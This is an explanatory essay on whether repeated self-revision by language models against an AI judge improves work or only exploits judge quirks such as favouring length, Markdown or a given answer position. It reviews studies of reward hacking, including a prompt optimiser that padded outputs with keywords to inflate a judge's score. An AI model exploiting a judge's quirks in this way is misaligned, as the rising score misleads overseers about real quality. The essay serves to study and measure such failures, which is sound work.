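# Does repeated self-revision by a language model converge on quality or on the judge's quirks?

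## How revision against a judge works, and what convergence can mean

In iterative self-revision, a language model rewrites its own output several times, guided by scores or comments. The model that rewrites is called the reviser, and the source of the scores or comments, usually also a language model, is called the judge. No person has to read the drafts in between, so ten rounds take little human effort, but nobody notices if the judge's scores stop reflecting the quality of the work.

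A judge's scores and the quality of the work can differ because judges have quirks. A quirk is a consistent difference between what a judge rewards and what the intended users value. For example, a judge might give higher marks to longer answers when readers would rather have shorter ones. After many rounds, a revision loop might produce better work or work that fits the judge's quirks. The score rises in both cases, so it can't be used within the loop to tell them apart.

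### The loop

In an imaginary example, an applicant for a job in a museum's education department asks a model to draft a cover letter and gets 150 words. The judge scores the letter 6 out of 10 against a rubric, a written list of criteria, and comments that it names no achievements. The reviser receives the letter and the comment, and adds that the applicant ran workshops for 400 schoolchildren. The judge gives the new version a 7 and calls its opening flat, so in the second rewrite the applicant is "thrilled" to apply. The judge's next two comments are that the letter needs a closer link to the museum's mission and more personal reflection. After the fifth rewrite, the letter closes with a paragraph on the joy of lifelong learning, is 300 words long and scores 9.

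The acceptance rule determines whether a rewrite is kept. Under automatic acceptance, each new version replaces the old one whatever its score, so the applicant gets the fifth rewrite. Under the other rule, a rewrite is kept only if the judge prefers it. In *Refine-n-Judge*, Cayir, Tao and colleagues (2025) had a model rewrite an answer and then compare the old and new versions for accuracy, completeness, clarity, conciseness and relevance. If the new answer won, the model tried to improve it in the next round; if not, the loop ended and the old answer was kept. They capped the loop at ten rounds, and it averaged 3.4 in one of their comparisons. In a worked example without the comparison step, the model kept rewriting and the answer grew wordier.

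An acceptance rule rejects rewrites that the judge rates as worse, but it also accepts rewrites that only the judge rates as better. Cayir and colleagues describe each answer in the chain as of "demonstrably higher quality" than the one before, but the procedure shows only that the judge preferred it. If the judge in the museum example favors warm wording, the rule accepts a rewrite that adds "thrilled" and then blocks any later rewrite that removes it.

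### Self-Refine

Much of the later work starts from a method of 2023. Madaan, Tandon and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Refine*, used one model for everything, with one prompt for writing the first draft, one for feedback and one for rewriting. If M is the model, x the task, y_t the draft after t rewrites and fb_t the feedback on it, then each round consists of two calls:

fb_t = M(feedback prompt, x, y_t)

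y_{t+1} = M(rewriting prompt, x, y_0, fb_0, …, y_t, fb_t)

The feedback call gets only the current draft, while the rewriting call gets every earlier draft and comment, so that the model can avoid repeating a mistake. The feedback prompt includes worked examples that propose a specific change to a specific phrase. The loop stops when the feedback contains a stop signal or after four rounds. It normally returns the last draft, but in one task, inventing acronyms, it returned the draft with the highest score because later drafts were sometimes worse.

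Across seven tasks, Madaan and colleagues reported an average gain of about 20 percentage points over the same models writing in a single pass. They used automatic checks for maths, code speed and sentences that had to contain given keywords. For dialogue, acronyms and turning a positive review into a negative one, they compared 150 outputs per dataset themselves, without knowing which method had produced each. They preferred the revised version to the single-pass one by 75% to 21% for reviews, 48% to 20% for dialogue and 45% to 12% for acronyms, with no preference in the remaining cases. They also used GPT-4 as a stand-in for human readers, and reported that its choices correlated with the human ones at 68 to 82%, depending on the task.

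The largest gain in the paper, from 25.4 to 74.6 in dialogue, is based on GPT-4's preferences between its own original and revised replies. GPT-4 also wrote the criticism used to revise them. Blind human comparisons also favoured the revisions and are better evidence, though the method's inventors did the judging.

Self-Refine now serves as a baseline for newer methods. *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* (2026) ran it for up to ten rounds with generic feedback prompts instead of task-specific ones, on the grounds that task-specific prompts can inflate the results. That seems a fair precaution, because a prompt written for one task gives the judge some of the experimenter's knowledge of that task.

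### Kinds of judge

Descriptions of these loops often run together two separate matters: which model does the judging, and what that model gets to read.

In the simplest arrangement, the same model revises and judges under different prompts, as in Self-Refine. The model may then show self-preference, rating its own text above equally good text from elsewhere. *Pride and Prejudice* (2024) found that this kind of bias grew as models refined their work using their own feedback, and that accurate feedback from an outside evaluator reduced it. A different model used as the judge may not share the reviser's blind spots, but it will have its own quirks.

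A separate judge can be the same model as the writer. A 2026 account by the AI company Anthropic describes a web-design system in which a generator and a standalone evaluator both run on its model Claude. The engineer who built the system found that models reliably overpraise their own work. Splitting the roles did not eliminate this, but making a standalone evaluator sceptical proved far easier than making the generator critical of itself. Anthropic also sells a similar loop to developers. According to its documentation, *Define outcomes*, a grader checks the work against the developer's rubric in a separate context window (the text a model has in front of it when it answers), so that the choices of the model doing the work do not influence the grade. The loop runs for three rounds by default and twenty at most, and ends early if the grader returns "satisfied". Anthropic's *New in Claude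 Managed Agents* (2026) recommends the loop for subjective quality too, such as whether copy matches a brand's voice.

A reward model is a narrower kind of judge that outputs a single number and is usually trained on people's choices between pairs of answers. *Test-Time Preference Optimization* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2025) puts one in a revision loop. A language model writes several answers and the reward model scores them. The language model then reads the best and worst, explains why one beat the other, turns the explanation into suggestions and writes a new batch. The final output is the highest-scoring answer from any round. In the paper's example, a question about good universities for robotics, four answers scored −6.5, −5.2, −0.3 and −3.5. The language model attributed the best score to a more comprehensive answer and the worst to naming only one university. These reasons were guesses,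 because the reward model had given only scores, and a preference for longer answers could have produced the same ones.

Setups also differ in whether the judge sees only the current draft or a running conversation with all the earlier drafts, comments and scores. *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement* (Pan, He and colleagues, 2024) used the same model in both arrangements. The online judge saw earlier rounds and guided the revision, while the offline judge read one essay at a time and had no influence on the revision.

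A judge is fixed, in the strict sense, if its weights (the numbers that training sets inside a model), instructions and view of the task stay the same in every round. A reward model that scores each draft on its own is fixed. So is the judge in Self-Refine, because the feedback call never includes earlier drafts, and so is a different model that starts afresh each round with the same rubric. Random sampling may still give the same letter a 7 today and an 8 tomorrow, but the odds of each score stay the same. A judge inside a growing conversation is not fixed, even though its weights are. By round five its context includes four rounds of its own advice, so it might score the same words differently than it would have at the start. Anthropic's engineer gave the evaluator examples with detailed scores partly to reduce this sort of drift. For larger software projects, the same engineer had the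 generator and evaluator agree before each stage on what would count as finished, so the reviser helped set the standard.

The judge in Refine-n-Judge is a borderline case. Its instructions never change, but it compares each rewrite with the last accepted version, so it produces a series of preferences rather than scores on a common scale.

When a fixed judge's scores rise steadily over many drafts, the text has changed in ways the judge rewards. But if the judge's input includes earlier rounds, some of the rise may come from a shift in how it scores.

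### Three meanings of convergence

Convergence in revision can mean that the text stops changing, that the judge's score stops rising, or that the work settles at a higher quality. Establishing the third requires an independent measure that the loop never optimised, such as blind ratings by people or a known right answer.

A text is a fixed point if the reviser, asked to revise it again, returns it unchanged or nearly so. In *Do Language Models Converge to Themselves?*, Wu, Xu and colleagues (2026) measure the change between versions by counting the single-character edits needed to turn one into the next and dividing by the length of the longer version. They call a text an approximate fixed point when this figure stays below 0.02 and the word count changes by less than 3% for two rewrites in a row. For a 300-word letter, this allows about 35 single-character edits per rewrite.

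A text can stop changing and satisfy the judge without getting any better. In the Self-Refine experiments on maths problems, ChatGPT's feedback was "everything looks good" in 94% of cases, which left little to revise. Accuracy rose from 74.8% to 75.0%.

The text can also keep changing after the score stops rising. In one acronym example from the same paper, four successive versions scored 11, 17, 12 and 17 out of 25. The second and fourth were different acronyms with equal scores, so a loop could move among such versions indefinitely. In Anthropic's web design runs, which lasted 5 to 15 rounds, the evaluator's scores rose and then levelled off, and the engineer regularly preferred a middle version to the last. One site for an imaginary museum had become a polished dark landing page by the ninth round. In the tenth, the generator discarded it and built a three-dimensional gallery. Its instructions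 allowed such a change of direction, so the stability of the earlier rounds was little guide to the final design.

People worry most about a score that rises without any gain in quality. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes an automatic optimiser that rewrote another model's instructions to raise the score a judge gave. The judge gave heavy weight to certain keywords, so the optimiser raised the score by wrapping every explanation in a rigid, meaningless preamble full of them. Pan and colleagues found a subtler version in essays, where the online judge's score rose while human ratings stalled or fell. Over-optimisation is the stage at which the judge's score still rises but the independent measure stalls or falls.

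A draft can also improve without its score changing. Suppose the cover letter gives the wrong year for the workshops, and the reviser corrects it from the applicant's CV, which the judge has not seen. The letter is better, but its score stays at 9. Work can improve before the revisions converge, as in Self-Refine's keyword task, where average coverage rose from 29.0 to 40.3, 46.7 and 49.7 over three rewrites and was still rising at the last one.

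A stopping rule can also make a loop look as if it has converged when it hasn't. Refine-n-Judge ends the loop the first time the judge prefers the old version, so every text eventually stops changing. If a loop "converged after four rounds", the judge may only have rejected the fifth draft, and the reviser might have written something quite different if asked again.

### The reviser's own habits

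Revision can also converge on the reviser's own habits, such as favourite openings and a usual sentence length, because each rewrite is a chance to apply them. Wu and colleagues had GPT-5.5 revise 50 conference abstracts without a judge, and the abstracts still reached approximate fixed points within ten rewrites. In *Reflection or Re-Generation?*, Tao, Friedland and colleagues (2026) found signs that models drifted towards their default answers when they revised without outside information, on a task where people improved.

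So "thrilled" in the cover letter may have come from either the judge or the reviser. Swapping the judge while keeping the same reviser can help show which. If the final letters differ, the judge shaped them. If they all still contain "thrilled", the word probably comes from the reviser, and a run with no judge should produce it too. This test is hard to interpret when one model does both jobs, because the reviser may share the quirk that swapping the judge removes. Shared criteria can also affect the reviser directly. Anthropic's engineer gave the same criteria to the generator and the evaluator, and found that the phrase "the best designs are museum quality" pushed designs towards a similar look. Even before any feedback, the first drafts were better than designs made without the criteria. An experiment that changes the judge's rubric should therefore keep the reviser's instructions the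 same.

### The comparison with Delphi

Researchers have studied a similar process in people for decades. Delphi is a procedure for combining expert opinion that grew out of work by Norman Dalkey and Olaf Helmer at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, which Dalkey (1969), in *The Delphi Method*, dates to 1953. It has three defining features, which Dalkey (1967), in *Delphi*, explains by the faults of committees. Panellists answer a questionnaire anonymously, so that whoever talks most cannot dominate. They answer in several rounds with controlled feedback: the organisers send back a summary, typically the median and the range of the middle half of the answers, and ask those far from the median to give reasons, which then go round for rebuttal. And the group's answer is a statistic, usually the median of the final estimates, so nobody has to give in for the sake of agreement.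 (Khodyakov (2023) counts four features, by listing the rounds and the feedback separately.)

The comparison is useful because Delphi has the same ambiguity and a longer record of attempts to resolve it. Dalkey wrote that when nobody can check the answers, all one can say is that opinions converge. He saw three possible causes: information passing between panellists, rethinking the problem, and social pressure. In the revision loop, similarly, a judge's comment may contain information the reviser lacked, the reviser may just be trying again, or it may be conforming, which means moving towards the position of the group or the judge without better reasons or information. Delphi researchers could set questions with known answers and add control groups that got no feedback. They found that panels sometimes became more accurate and sometimes only more alike.

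The analogy is limited because a fixed judge keeps its quirks however good the drafts are. A panel pools what many people know, and its median can shift from round to round, so a panellist who knows the answer has some chance of persuading the others.

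## What theory predicts when the judge is imperfect

A judge's score mixes the quality of a draft with the judge's mistakes about it. In symbols,

J = Q + B + e

where J is the score, Q the quality as the intended users would rate it, B the judge's quirk and e random error. B depends on the draft but stays the same each time the judge rates that draft. The error e varies from one rating to the next and averages zero. (A single scale for quality is a simplification, because readers disagree about what makes a good letter.)

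If we leave random error aside for now and the loop keeps a rewrite only when the judge prefers it, every accepted draft has a higher J than the one before. The loop ends when the reviser cannot produce a draft that scores higher. The final draft therefore maximizes J among the drafts within the reviser's reach, but it also maximizes Q only in special cases. In the simplest case, the judge overrates every draft by the same amount, so B has no effect on which draft wins. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) defines a misspecified reward as one that fails to preserve the true order of preference, and overrating every draft equally preserves that order. The maxima of J and Q also coincide if B and Q happen to peak at the same draft, or if an outside constraint such as a word limit stops the text at the right point.

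### A worked example

In the cover letter example, let L be the letter's length in hundreds of words. Suppose recruiters like 300 words best, so that Q = 8 − (L − 3)²/2, and the judge adds two points for every hundred words, so that J = Q + 2L.

| Words | Quality (Q) | Judge's score (J) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 6 | 8 |
| 200 | 7.5 | 11.5 |
| 300 | 8 | 14 |
| 400 | 7.5 | 15.5 |
| 500 | 6 | 16 |
| 600 | 3.5 | 15.5 |

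Revision starts with a 100-word letter and stops at 500 words, because a longer letter would score lower. By then the score has doubled, but quality has risen from 6 to 8 at 300 words and fallen back to 6. You can't see that peak from the scores alone, because successive gains shrink steadily from 3.5 points to 2.5, 1.5 and 0.5, much as they would if the letter were approaching its best length.

If the judge adds b points per hundred words instead of two, revision stops at L = 3 + b, because beyond that length quality falls faster than the bonus rises. Quality there is 8 − b²/2. A bonus of one point leads to 400 words and a quality of 7.5, and half a point leads to 350 words and almost 7.9. Halving the bonus cuts the loss in quality to a quarter, so a judge with a small quirk may do nearly as well as a perfect one. With a bonus of three points, the letter reaches 600 words and a quality of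 3.5, worse than the first draft. Whether revision helps also depends on the starting length. Under the original two-point bonus, a 300-word letter can only get worse, but a 50-word one (quality about 4.9) improves when it grows to 500.

Some features raise the score without affecting quality. If the judge rewards a warm tone and recruiters are indifferent to it, no loss of quality offsets the bonus, so the loop adds warmth until the score hits its ceiling or the reviser runs out of ways to add more. The keyword-filled preamble in *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* fits this case. It raised the pass rate for reasoning from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the system's precision in finding defects did not change.

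Few features stay free for long, though, because they compete for space and the reader's attention. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, modelled an agent whose objective covers only some of the things its designer cares about, in a world where more of one thing means less of another. For example, a recommendation system maximises advertising revenue and the quality of engagement, but its designer also values varied content and the well-being of the community. Overall value rises at first and later falls. They proved that if such a process settles, everything missing from the objective ends at its lowest possible level. The losses can grow without limit if a missing item can fall far enough and gains elsewhere cannot keep compensating. A rubric that mentions achievements and warmth but not clarity could likewise drive down the clarity of a letter with a word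 limit. In their model, the designer can avoid these losses by changing the objective as the situation changes, which is impossible with a fixed judge.

### Goodhart's law

All this is a case of Goodhart's law, usually quoted as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". According to *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025), the law began as a remark on monetary economics by Charles Goodhart in 1975. Keith Hoskin later reworded it, and Marilyn Strathern popularised it in 1997.

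Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) classified several mechanisms behind Goodhart's law. In the "regressional" form, as *Embedded Agency* (2019) explains, the measure correlates imperfectly with the goal, so picking the highest scores partly picks errors. In the "extremal" form, the correlation holds among ordinary cases but breaks down at the extremes. *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) also summarises a "causal" form, in which measure and goal are correlated but neither produces the other. For example, a judge may have learned to associate length with quality in cover letters because well-qualified applicants have more to report, but adding words to a letter does not add qualifications. In the "adversarial" form, which the paper also summarises, somebody games the measure.

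The extremal form is particularly hard to detect by testing a judge before using it. In the worked example, a developer who compared the judge with recruiters on letters of 100 to 300 words would find that their rankings matched exactly, but the loop then produces letters outside that range. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) proves a related result about choosing treatments from past data. Even if a model is accurate on average and analysts check its choice on separate data, the predicted benefit may be wholly illusory, because the optimiser picks a treatment from a region where data are sparse.

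The harm from an imperfect judge also depends on how large its rare mistakes are. Majka and El-Mhamdi write the measure as the goal plus a discrepancy, which here would be B and e together, and ask what happens to the goal as the required score rises. If both follow normal distributions and the goal varies more than the discrepancy, the goal keeps rising, which they call benign, although the score becomes almost useless for ranking the best candidates against each other. In another of their examples, the discrepancy is occasionally enormous, and the goal tends to be low when it is. Raising the required score then drives the goal towards its minimum. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) had already found only a very weak effect with normal errors and a potentially strong one with heavy-tailed errors, whose extremes are much more common than in a normal distribution.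 A 1-to-10 scale limits how wrong a judge can be about a draft, but a reward model's output usually has no such limit.

### Random error

Now suppose that the judge has no quirk and only random error. A draft with a high score is then probably both good and lucky. If quality and error are independent and normally distributed, the share of its advantage that is real is

Var(Q) / (Var(Q) + Var(e))

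where Var is the variance among drafts. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) uses this formula for regressional Goodhart. When quality and error vary equally, half the observed gain is real. If drafts average 6 and one of them scores 8, the best estimate of its quality is 7, and new ratings of it would average 7 as well. This is regression to the mean.

Random error of this kind wastes effort, but it doesn't make a longer search harmful. If quality and error each have a standard deviation of one point, the best-scoring of 4 drafts will on average score about 1.5 points above the mean, and its actual quality will be about 0.7 points above the mean. With 16 drafts, these figures rise to 2.5 and 1.25. The *Scaling Laws* paper, however, observed quality falling under strong optimisation, and concluded that either the noise broke these assumptions or another form of Goodhart's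 law was involved.

The reassuring result compares the chosen draft with the average draft. A revision loop compares it with the current version, which may be much better than the average rewrite. Hu and Tang (2026) work out the consequence in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*. Suppose a typical rewrite lowers quality by one standard deviation of the judge's error. The judge will accept it only if it overrates the rewrite by more than that amount, and among accepted rewrites the overrating averages about 1.5 standard deviations. The log then shows an average gain of half a standard deviation, although quality fell by one.

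Hu and Tang tested the theory on language models that rewrote their own instructions for classification and maths tasks. After the first rewrite, only 4 to 39% of further rewrites improved on the current version. When the loop chose between versions using the same 16 test items throughout, its final score exceeded accuracy on fresh items by 13 to 20 points. With 256 items, the gap was 1 to 5 points. The noise came from small test sets rather than from a language model's judgement, but the same arithmetic of selection applies. But the loops did not clearly get worse. In the setting where early runs had suggested a decline, a pre-registered repeat ended 0.6 points below the start, which is within the margin of error, while the loop's own score rose by 12.5 points. Hu and Tang suggest that an effect they call lock-in may limit decline. A version accepted through luck keeps its inflated score,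 and later rewrites have to beat that score. For example, a cover letter that got a 9 by luck would be hard to replace, even with a better one.

Averaging several ratings of the same draft reduces random error. If half the gain in score is real when each draft is rated once, 80% is real when four ratings are averaged and 90% when nine are. Every rating includes the quirk, so the average approaches Q + B rather than Q. With a thousand ratings per draft, the worked example would still end at 500 words, only more reliably. Averaging over different judges can cancel quirks they don't share, but a preference for length that they all share would remain.

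*Reels-RSI* (2026) describes a self-improvement loop for explainer videos in which the judge favoured whichever version came second. The judge voted three times on each topic in alternating order, which put the new version second twice and inflated its margin. Because the developers knew about this bias, they could correct for it by counting only votes for the version shown first. The new version still led, but three of the eight topics became ties.

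*Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* (Yi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) also separates noise from bias. It studies a model that is repeatedly retrained on those of its outputs that a fixed verifier accepts. For linear regression, it proves that with enough data the model converges on the verifier's estimate of the truth, wherever the model started. If the verifier is unbiased, that estimate is the right answer. If it is slightly biased, early rounds help because filtering removes noise, but the gains later level off or reverse. A strongly biased verifier makes the model worse. A stricter verifier gets the model to the same end point faster. The proof concerns retraining rather than self-revision, and it assumes a single true answer, which a cover letter doesn't have.

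### Why revision might still improve the work

Self-revision could bring real improvement if judging is easier than writing. Checking a completed sudoku takes less skill than solving one, and a model that rarely writes a good opening line might still recognise one among ten. *Mind the Gap* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) measures this with the generation-verification gap. A model writes many answers, a verifier discards the ones it rates poorly, and the gap is the average quality of the remaining answers minus the average quality of all of them. If 40% of all the answers are right and 55% of the remaining ones are, the gap is 15 percentage points.

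The gap is positive whenever scores and quality correlate positively among the answers the model produces. A quirk can therefore be large without doing harm, as long as it isn't too negatively correlated with quality. The correlation between scores and quality can change as the drafts change. In the length example, it is positive among letters of 100 to 300 words and negative among letters of 300 to 500, so the judge improves the letters early in the loop and makes them worse later.

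Song and colleagues found that the gap depends heavily on the task and the model. On school maths problems, the smallest models had almost no gap. On trivia questions, the gap stayed below one point at every size, presumably because checking an answer requires the same fact as producing it. On small sudoku puzzles, only the largest models benefited, but their gains were large. One solved 8.8% of the puzzles unaided, and selection added 17 points. A bigger verifier widened the gap, while a bigger generator narrowed it because its mistakes were harder to spot. When they retrained models on the maths answers those models had selected, the gap fell to almost nothing within two or three rounds. The answers also became less varied, perhaps because the models had rejected answers that were right but unusual.

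Huang, Block and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, described the process as "sharpening", in which the model uses its own ratings to shift its output towards the answers it rates highest. This brings out knowledge the model already has but cannot easily reach, because calculating the probability of a given answer is easy but finding the most probable complete answer can be computationally intractable. In their experiments, drawing 50 answers and keeping the most probable one often beat ordinary word-by-word generation. Their basic method requires "coverage", meaning the model must already give good answers a reasonable probability. The model's ratings must also track quality, or sharpening will over-optimise for the model's own quirks.

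Later work studied where repeated improvement ends. *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025) found a positive gap on three datasets when the verifier was a majority vote among a model's answers. In *Theoretical Modeling of Large Language Model Self-Improvement Training Dynamics Through Solver-Verifier Gap*, Sun, Liang and colleagues (2025) derived equations in which a model approaches a limit exponentially, and a larger initial gap gives a better limit. But the equations measure ability by the model's confidence in its answers, so a model that became more confident in wrong answers would count as improved.

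*A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) derives a limit on accuracy for loops that accept every rewrite, where each answer is either right or wrong. Let k be the chance that a rewrite keeps a right answer right, and f the chance that it fixes a wrong one. If both stay constant, accuracy converges on f / (1 − k + f), whatever its starting value. With k = 0.9 and f = 0.3, the limit is 75%. A model that starts at 50% reaches 60% after one round and 66% after two, while one that starts at 90% falls towards 75%. If an infallible judge protects every right answer, k is 1 and accuracy approaches 100%.

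### Predictions that evidence can test

A rising score is compatible with all of the following outcomes.

| Condition | Predicted result on an independent measure |
|---|---|
| The judge ranks all reachable drafts as users would | Quality rises and levels off with the score |
| The judge rewards more of a feature than users want | Quality rises, then falls, possibly below the first draft |
| The judge rewards a feature that users don't mind | Quality stays the same |
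| The judge makes random errors, and rewrites are on average as good as the current draft | Quality rises, but by less than the score |
| The judge makes random errors, and most rewrites are harmful | Quality stalls or falls |
| The judge cannot tell good drafts from bad ones | Quality follows the average effect of rewriting |

If the same judge rates the first and last drafts again and the gain shrinks, part of the original gain was random error. Hu and Tang did the equivalent with 64 unused test items, which removed the average exaggeration but left individual estimates off by about 6 points. Any gain that remains could still come from a quirk of the judge.

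The theories also predict that revision can improve weak first drafts the most, and that further rounds can do the most harm to a draft that is already close to what users want. The harm should be greatest when the judge rewards something that can grow indefinitely, such as length.

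## Which quirks judges have been shown to have

How much harm a fixed judge can do depends on what it rewards besides quality. Researchers usually look for this by changing one feature of an answer, such as its length, while keeping the content the same. If the judge's verdict changes, the feature must have affected it. But if readers like the feature too, the preference is not a quirk.

Most of the judges in these tests date from 2024 and 2025 and are no longer the strongest models.

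### Length

Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, gave five judges 50 pairs of answers in which one answer expanded the other to about 2.8 times its length without adding facts. The judges could choose either answer or call a tie, and a tie was correct. Soumik's bias score is the share of pairs in which a judge chose the longer answer minus the share in which it chose the shorter one. Llama 3.3 scored +0.44, Gemini 2.5 Pro +0.40, Gemini 2.5 Flash +0.24, GPT-4o −0.04 and Claude Sonnet 4 −0.12. In another 25 pairs, Soumik compared a full answer with the same answer cut to about 40% of its length, and every judge chose the full answer at least 88% of the time. All five judges can therefore recognise a complete answer, but Llama and the two Gemini models also favour padding.

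*Conditional Accuracy Profiles* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) used 2,092 questions with known answers on medicine, law, maths, science, logic and general knowledge. Each question had a correct answer and a flawed one, which GPT-4o wrote with a single planted error: an invented fact, reversed logic, a claim without its hedges or a missing condition. Because the correct answer is known, when two verdicts on the same pair conflict, one of them must be wrong.

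GPT-4o then made two variants of each pair. In the padded variant, it expanded the flawed answer to about twice its length, kept the error and left the correct answer unchanged. In the polished variant, it rewrote both answers in a more formal and authoritative tone, without changing any facts and with at most a 20% change in length. Seven judges chose the better answer, with no ties allowed. The table gives the percentage of verdicts that changed.

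| Judge | Flawed answer padded | Both answers polished | Order swapped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 5.9 | 4.9 | 3.1 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 12.2 | 4.7 | 6.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 12.9 | 2.0 | 6.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 15.9 | 4.6 | 7.5 |
| GPT-4o | 33.3 | 4.5 | 12.7 |
| Llama 3.3 | 34.0 | 2.9 | 17.0 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 41.4 | 9.4 | 19.1 |

All seven judges were right on 88% of the plain pairs when the correct answer came first, so most of the changes under padding were probably switches to the padded, flawed answer. The instructions may have contributed to these switches, because the judges had to decide which answer was more "accurate, complete, and reliable", and a padded answer can look more complete.

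GPT-4o was neutral about length in Soumik's test, but padding changed a third of its verdicts in the October study. In an earlier test from *Justice or Prejudice?* (Ye, Wang and colleagues, 2025), lengthening an answer changed only 2% of GPT-4o's choices, and 5 to 12% for five other 2024 judges. The results may differ because of how close the answers were in quality. Ye and colleagues found that biases mattered less on factual questions, where one answer was clearly better, than on a more varied set. The errors in the October study were deliberately subtle. Successive drafts of a cover letter are also close in quality, so even a modest quirk could decide which one the judge prefers.

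Li and colleagues found a different weakness in their best judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5. It was right on only 86% of pairs with a missing condition, compared with 97 to 99% of pairs with the other three kinds of error. GPT-4o-mini, the least accurate judge overall, was right on 95% of the missing-condition pairs. Deleting a condition makes an answer slightly shorter, so a preference for longer answers may have helped the weaker judge. In a revision loop, even a strong judge might accept a rewrite that reads well but has lost a necessary qualification.

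### When longer answers are better

A preference for longer answers is reasonable if they contain more useful information. Hu, Song and colleagues (2025) make this case in *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*. They split the win rate, the share of comparisons that a model's answers win against reference answers, into two components. Desirability covers qualities that don't depend on length, such as correctness and consistency. Information mass is the amount of information in the answer, measured by conditional entropy, which is roughly how much of the text could not have been predicted from the question. They assume that the quality a judge sees rises with the sum of the two.

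Hu and colleagues mainly used a November 2023 version of GPT-4 as the judge, and the same model wrote the answers. Answers pasted three times over, which added length but no information, lost to the reference answers more often than they won. Answers full of broad, unrelated detail also lost. But answers written to be thorough beat ordinary ones, which beat concise ones. So this judge rewarded extra content rather than length itself.

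Human raters preferred the detailed answers to the reference answers in 61.6% of cases and the concise ones in 10.8%. GPT-4's figures were 65.8% and 16.0%. The gap was about 50 points for both, so on this test GPT-4 favored detail no more than the raters did.

This is a good reason not to treat every preference for length as a quirk. But entropy counts any text that is hard to predict, whether or not a reader needs it. Raters comparing two answers on a screen may also appreciate thoroughness that an intended user, such as a recruiter with 200 letters to read, would not. And GPT-4 did sometimes misjudge length. In one example, about whether a tweet was offensive, it chose an answer of several hundred words where people chose the concise one.

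Reward models show a similar pattern. Hu and colleagues had ten of them score concise, ordinary and detailed answers, and all ten gave the detailed answers the highest average score and the concise ones the lowest. The detailed answers also contained more information, so this doesn't establish a quirk either.

### Length-controlled win rates

The same difficulty affects attempts to correct for length. AlpacaEval, a benchmark that compares models by their win rates, tended to favour models that wrote at length. In 2024, Dubois and colleagues introduced a length-controlled win rate for it. They fitted a logistic regression to the judge's verdicts, which in simplified form is

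log-odds of winning = model effect + a × length difference + instruction effect

The model effect is the general advantage of one model over the other, and the instruction effect accounts for some instructions suiting one model better. The length term depends on how much longer the model's answer is than the reference answer, with a coefficient a estimated from the data. Setting this term to zero gives an estimate of how often the model would have won if its answers had been as long as the reference answers.

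Length control removes whatever part of a judge's verdicts correlates with answer length, including any reward for useful content that makes answers longer. In a test by Hu and colleagues, it raised the win rate of concise answers to 35.2%, although human raters preferred them in only 10.8% of cases. It also lowered the win rate of answers written to be detailed, relevant and logical to 49.4%, although the raters preferred those in 66.7% of cases. Hu and colleagues propose instead comparing each answer with a reference answer in the same 200-word length range. With this method, the judge's win rates were within about one percentage point of the human ones on average.

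Neither method corrects for formatting or tone. Length control also adjusts an average after the judging and leaves each verdict unchanged. If the judge in a revision loop scores padded answers higher, a reviser still gains by padding, even if someone later reports a length-controlled win rate.

### Formatting, tone and order

Formatting had the largest effect in Soumik's tests. Each pair had the same content in plain prose and in Markdown, a markup for headings, bullet points and bold type. On the scale from −1 to 1, the preference for Markdown was +0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, +0.72 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, +0.68 for Claude Sonnet 4, +0.40 for Llama 3.3 and +0.10 for GPT-4o. Soumik varied the order of the two versions, so a preference for the first answer can't explain these results.

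To check whether Markdown is simply easier to read, Soumik showed 30 of the pairs to two people, who chose the Markdown version 57% of the time on average. On those pairs, GPT-4o chose it 53% of the time and the other four judges chose it 73 to 97% of the time. Two people are too few for a precise estimate, but the most extreme judges chose Markdown far more often than the people did. Asking the judges to reason step by step before giving a verdict reduced the preference, from 0.76 to 0.60 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 0.68 to 0.49 for Claude Sonnet 4.

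There is less evidence on whether judges prefer polished answers. In the October study, polishing both answers changed 2 to 9% of verdicts. That result shows how stable the verdicts are, but not whether a judge would prefer a polished answer to a plain one.

Ye and colleagues tested tone by rewriting answers to maths and science questions to sound emotional, for example cheerful or fearful. Their six judges changed their choice in 20 to 35% of pairs, compared with at most 3% when asked the same question again. The judges tended to turn against the emotional version, least when it was cheerful and most when it was fearful. The imaginary judge who liked "thrilled" had the opposite preference, though emotion suits a cover letter better than a maths answer. It is unclear whether the real judges' preference is a quirk, because people may also dislike fearful maths answers and the study had no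 human ratings of the rewritten answers.

A reviser can't exploit a judge's preference for the first or second answer by writing differently, because the comparison sets the order. Soumik's conclusion that order effects are now negligible seems too optimistic. It rests on a test with two identical answers, in which the judges could call a tie and showed a preference of at most 0.04 for either position. In the October study, judges had to choose between answers that differed subtly, and swapping the order changed 3 to 19% of verdicts. GPT-4o and Llama 3.3, which took part in both studies, were among the judges most affected. In a revision loop, a preference for one position can inflate a new version's lead, as it did with the explainer videos.

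Judges that give scores are also sensitive to how the prompt presents the rubric. Li, Dou and colleagues (2025) found in *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* that scores shifted when they reordered the rubric's levels or labelled them with letters or Roman numerals. The effect was small for GPT-4o and larger for Qwen3-8B, a small model. With the original prompt, DeepSeek-V3 gave the top mark to more than half of the answers on one dataset. These effects stay the same in every round if the judge is fixed, but a judge that gives full marks to half the drafts can do little to guide further revision.

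### Knowing that a text is a revision

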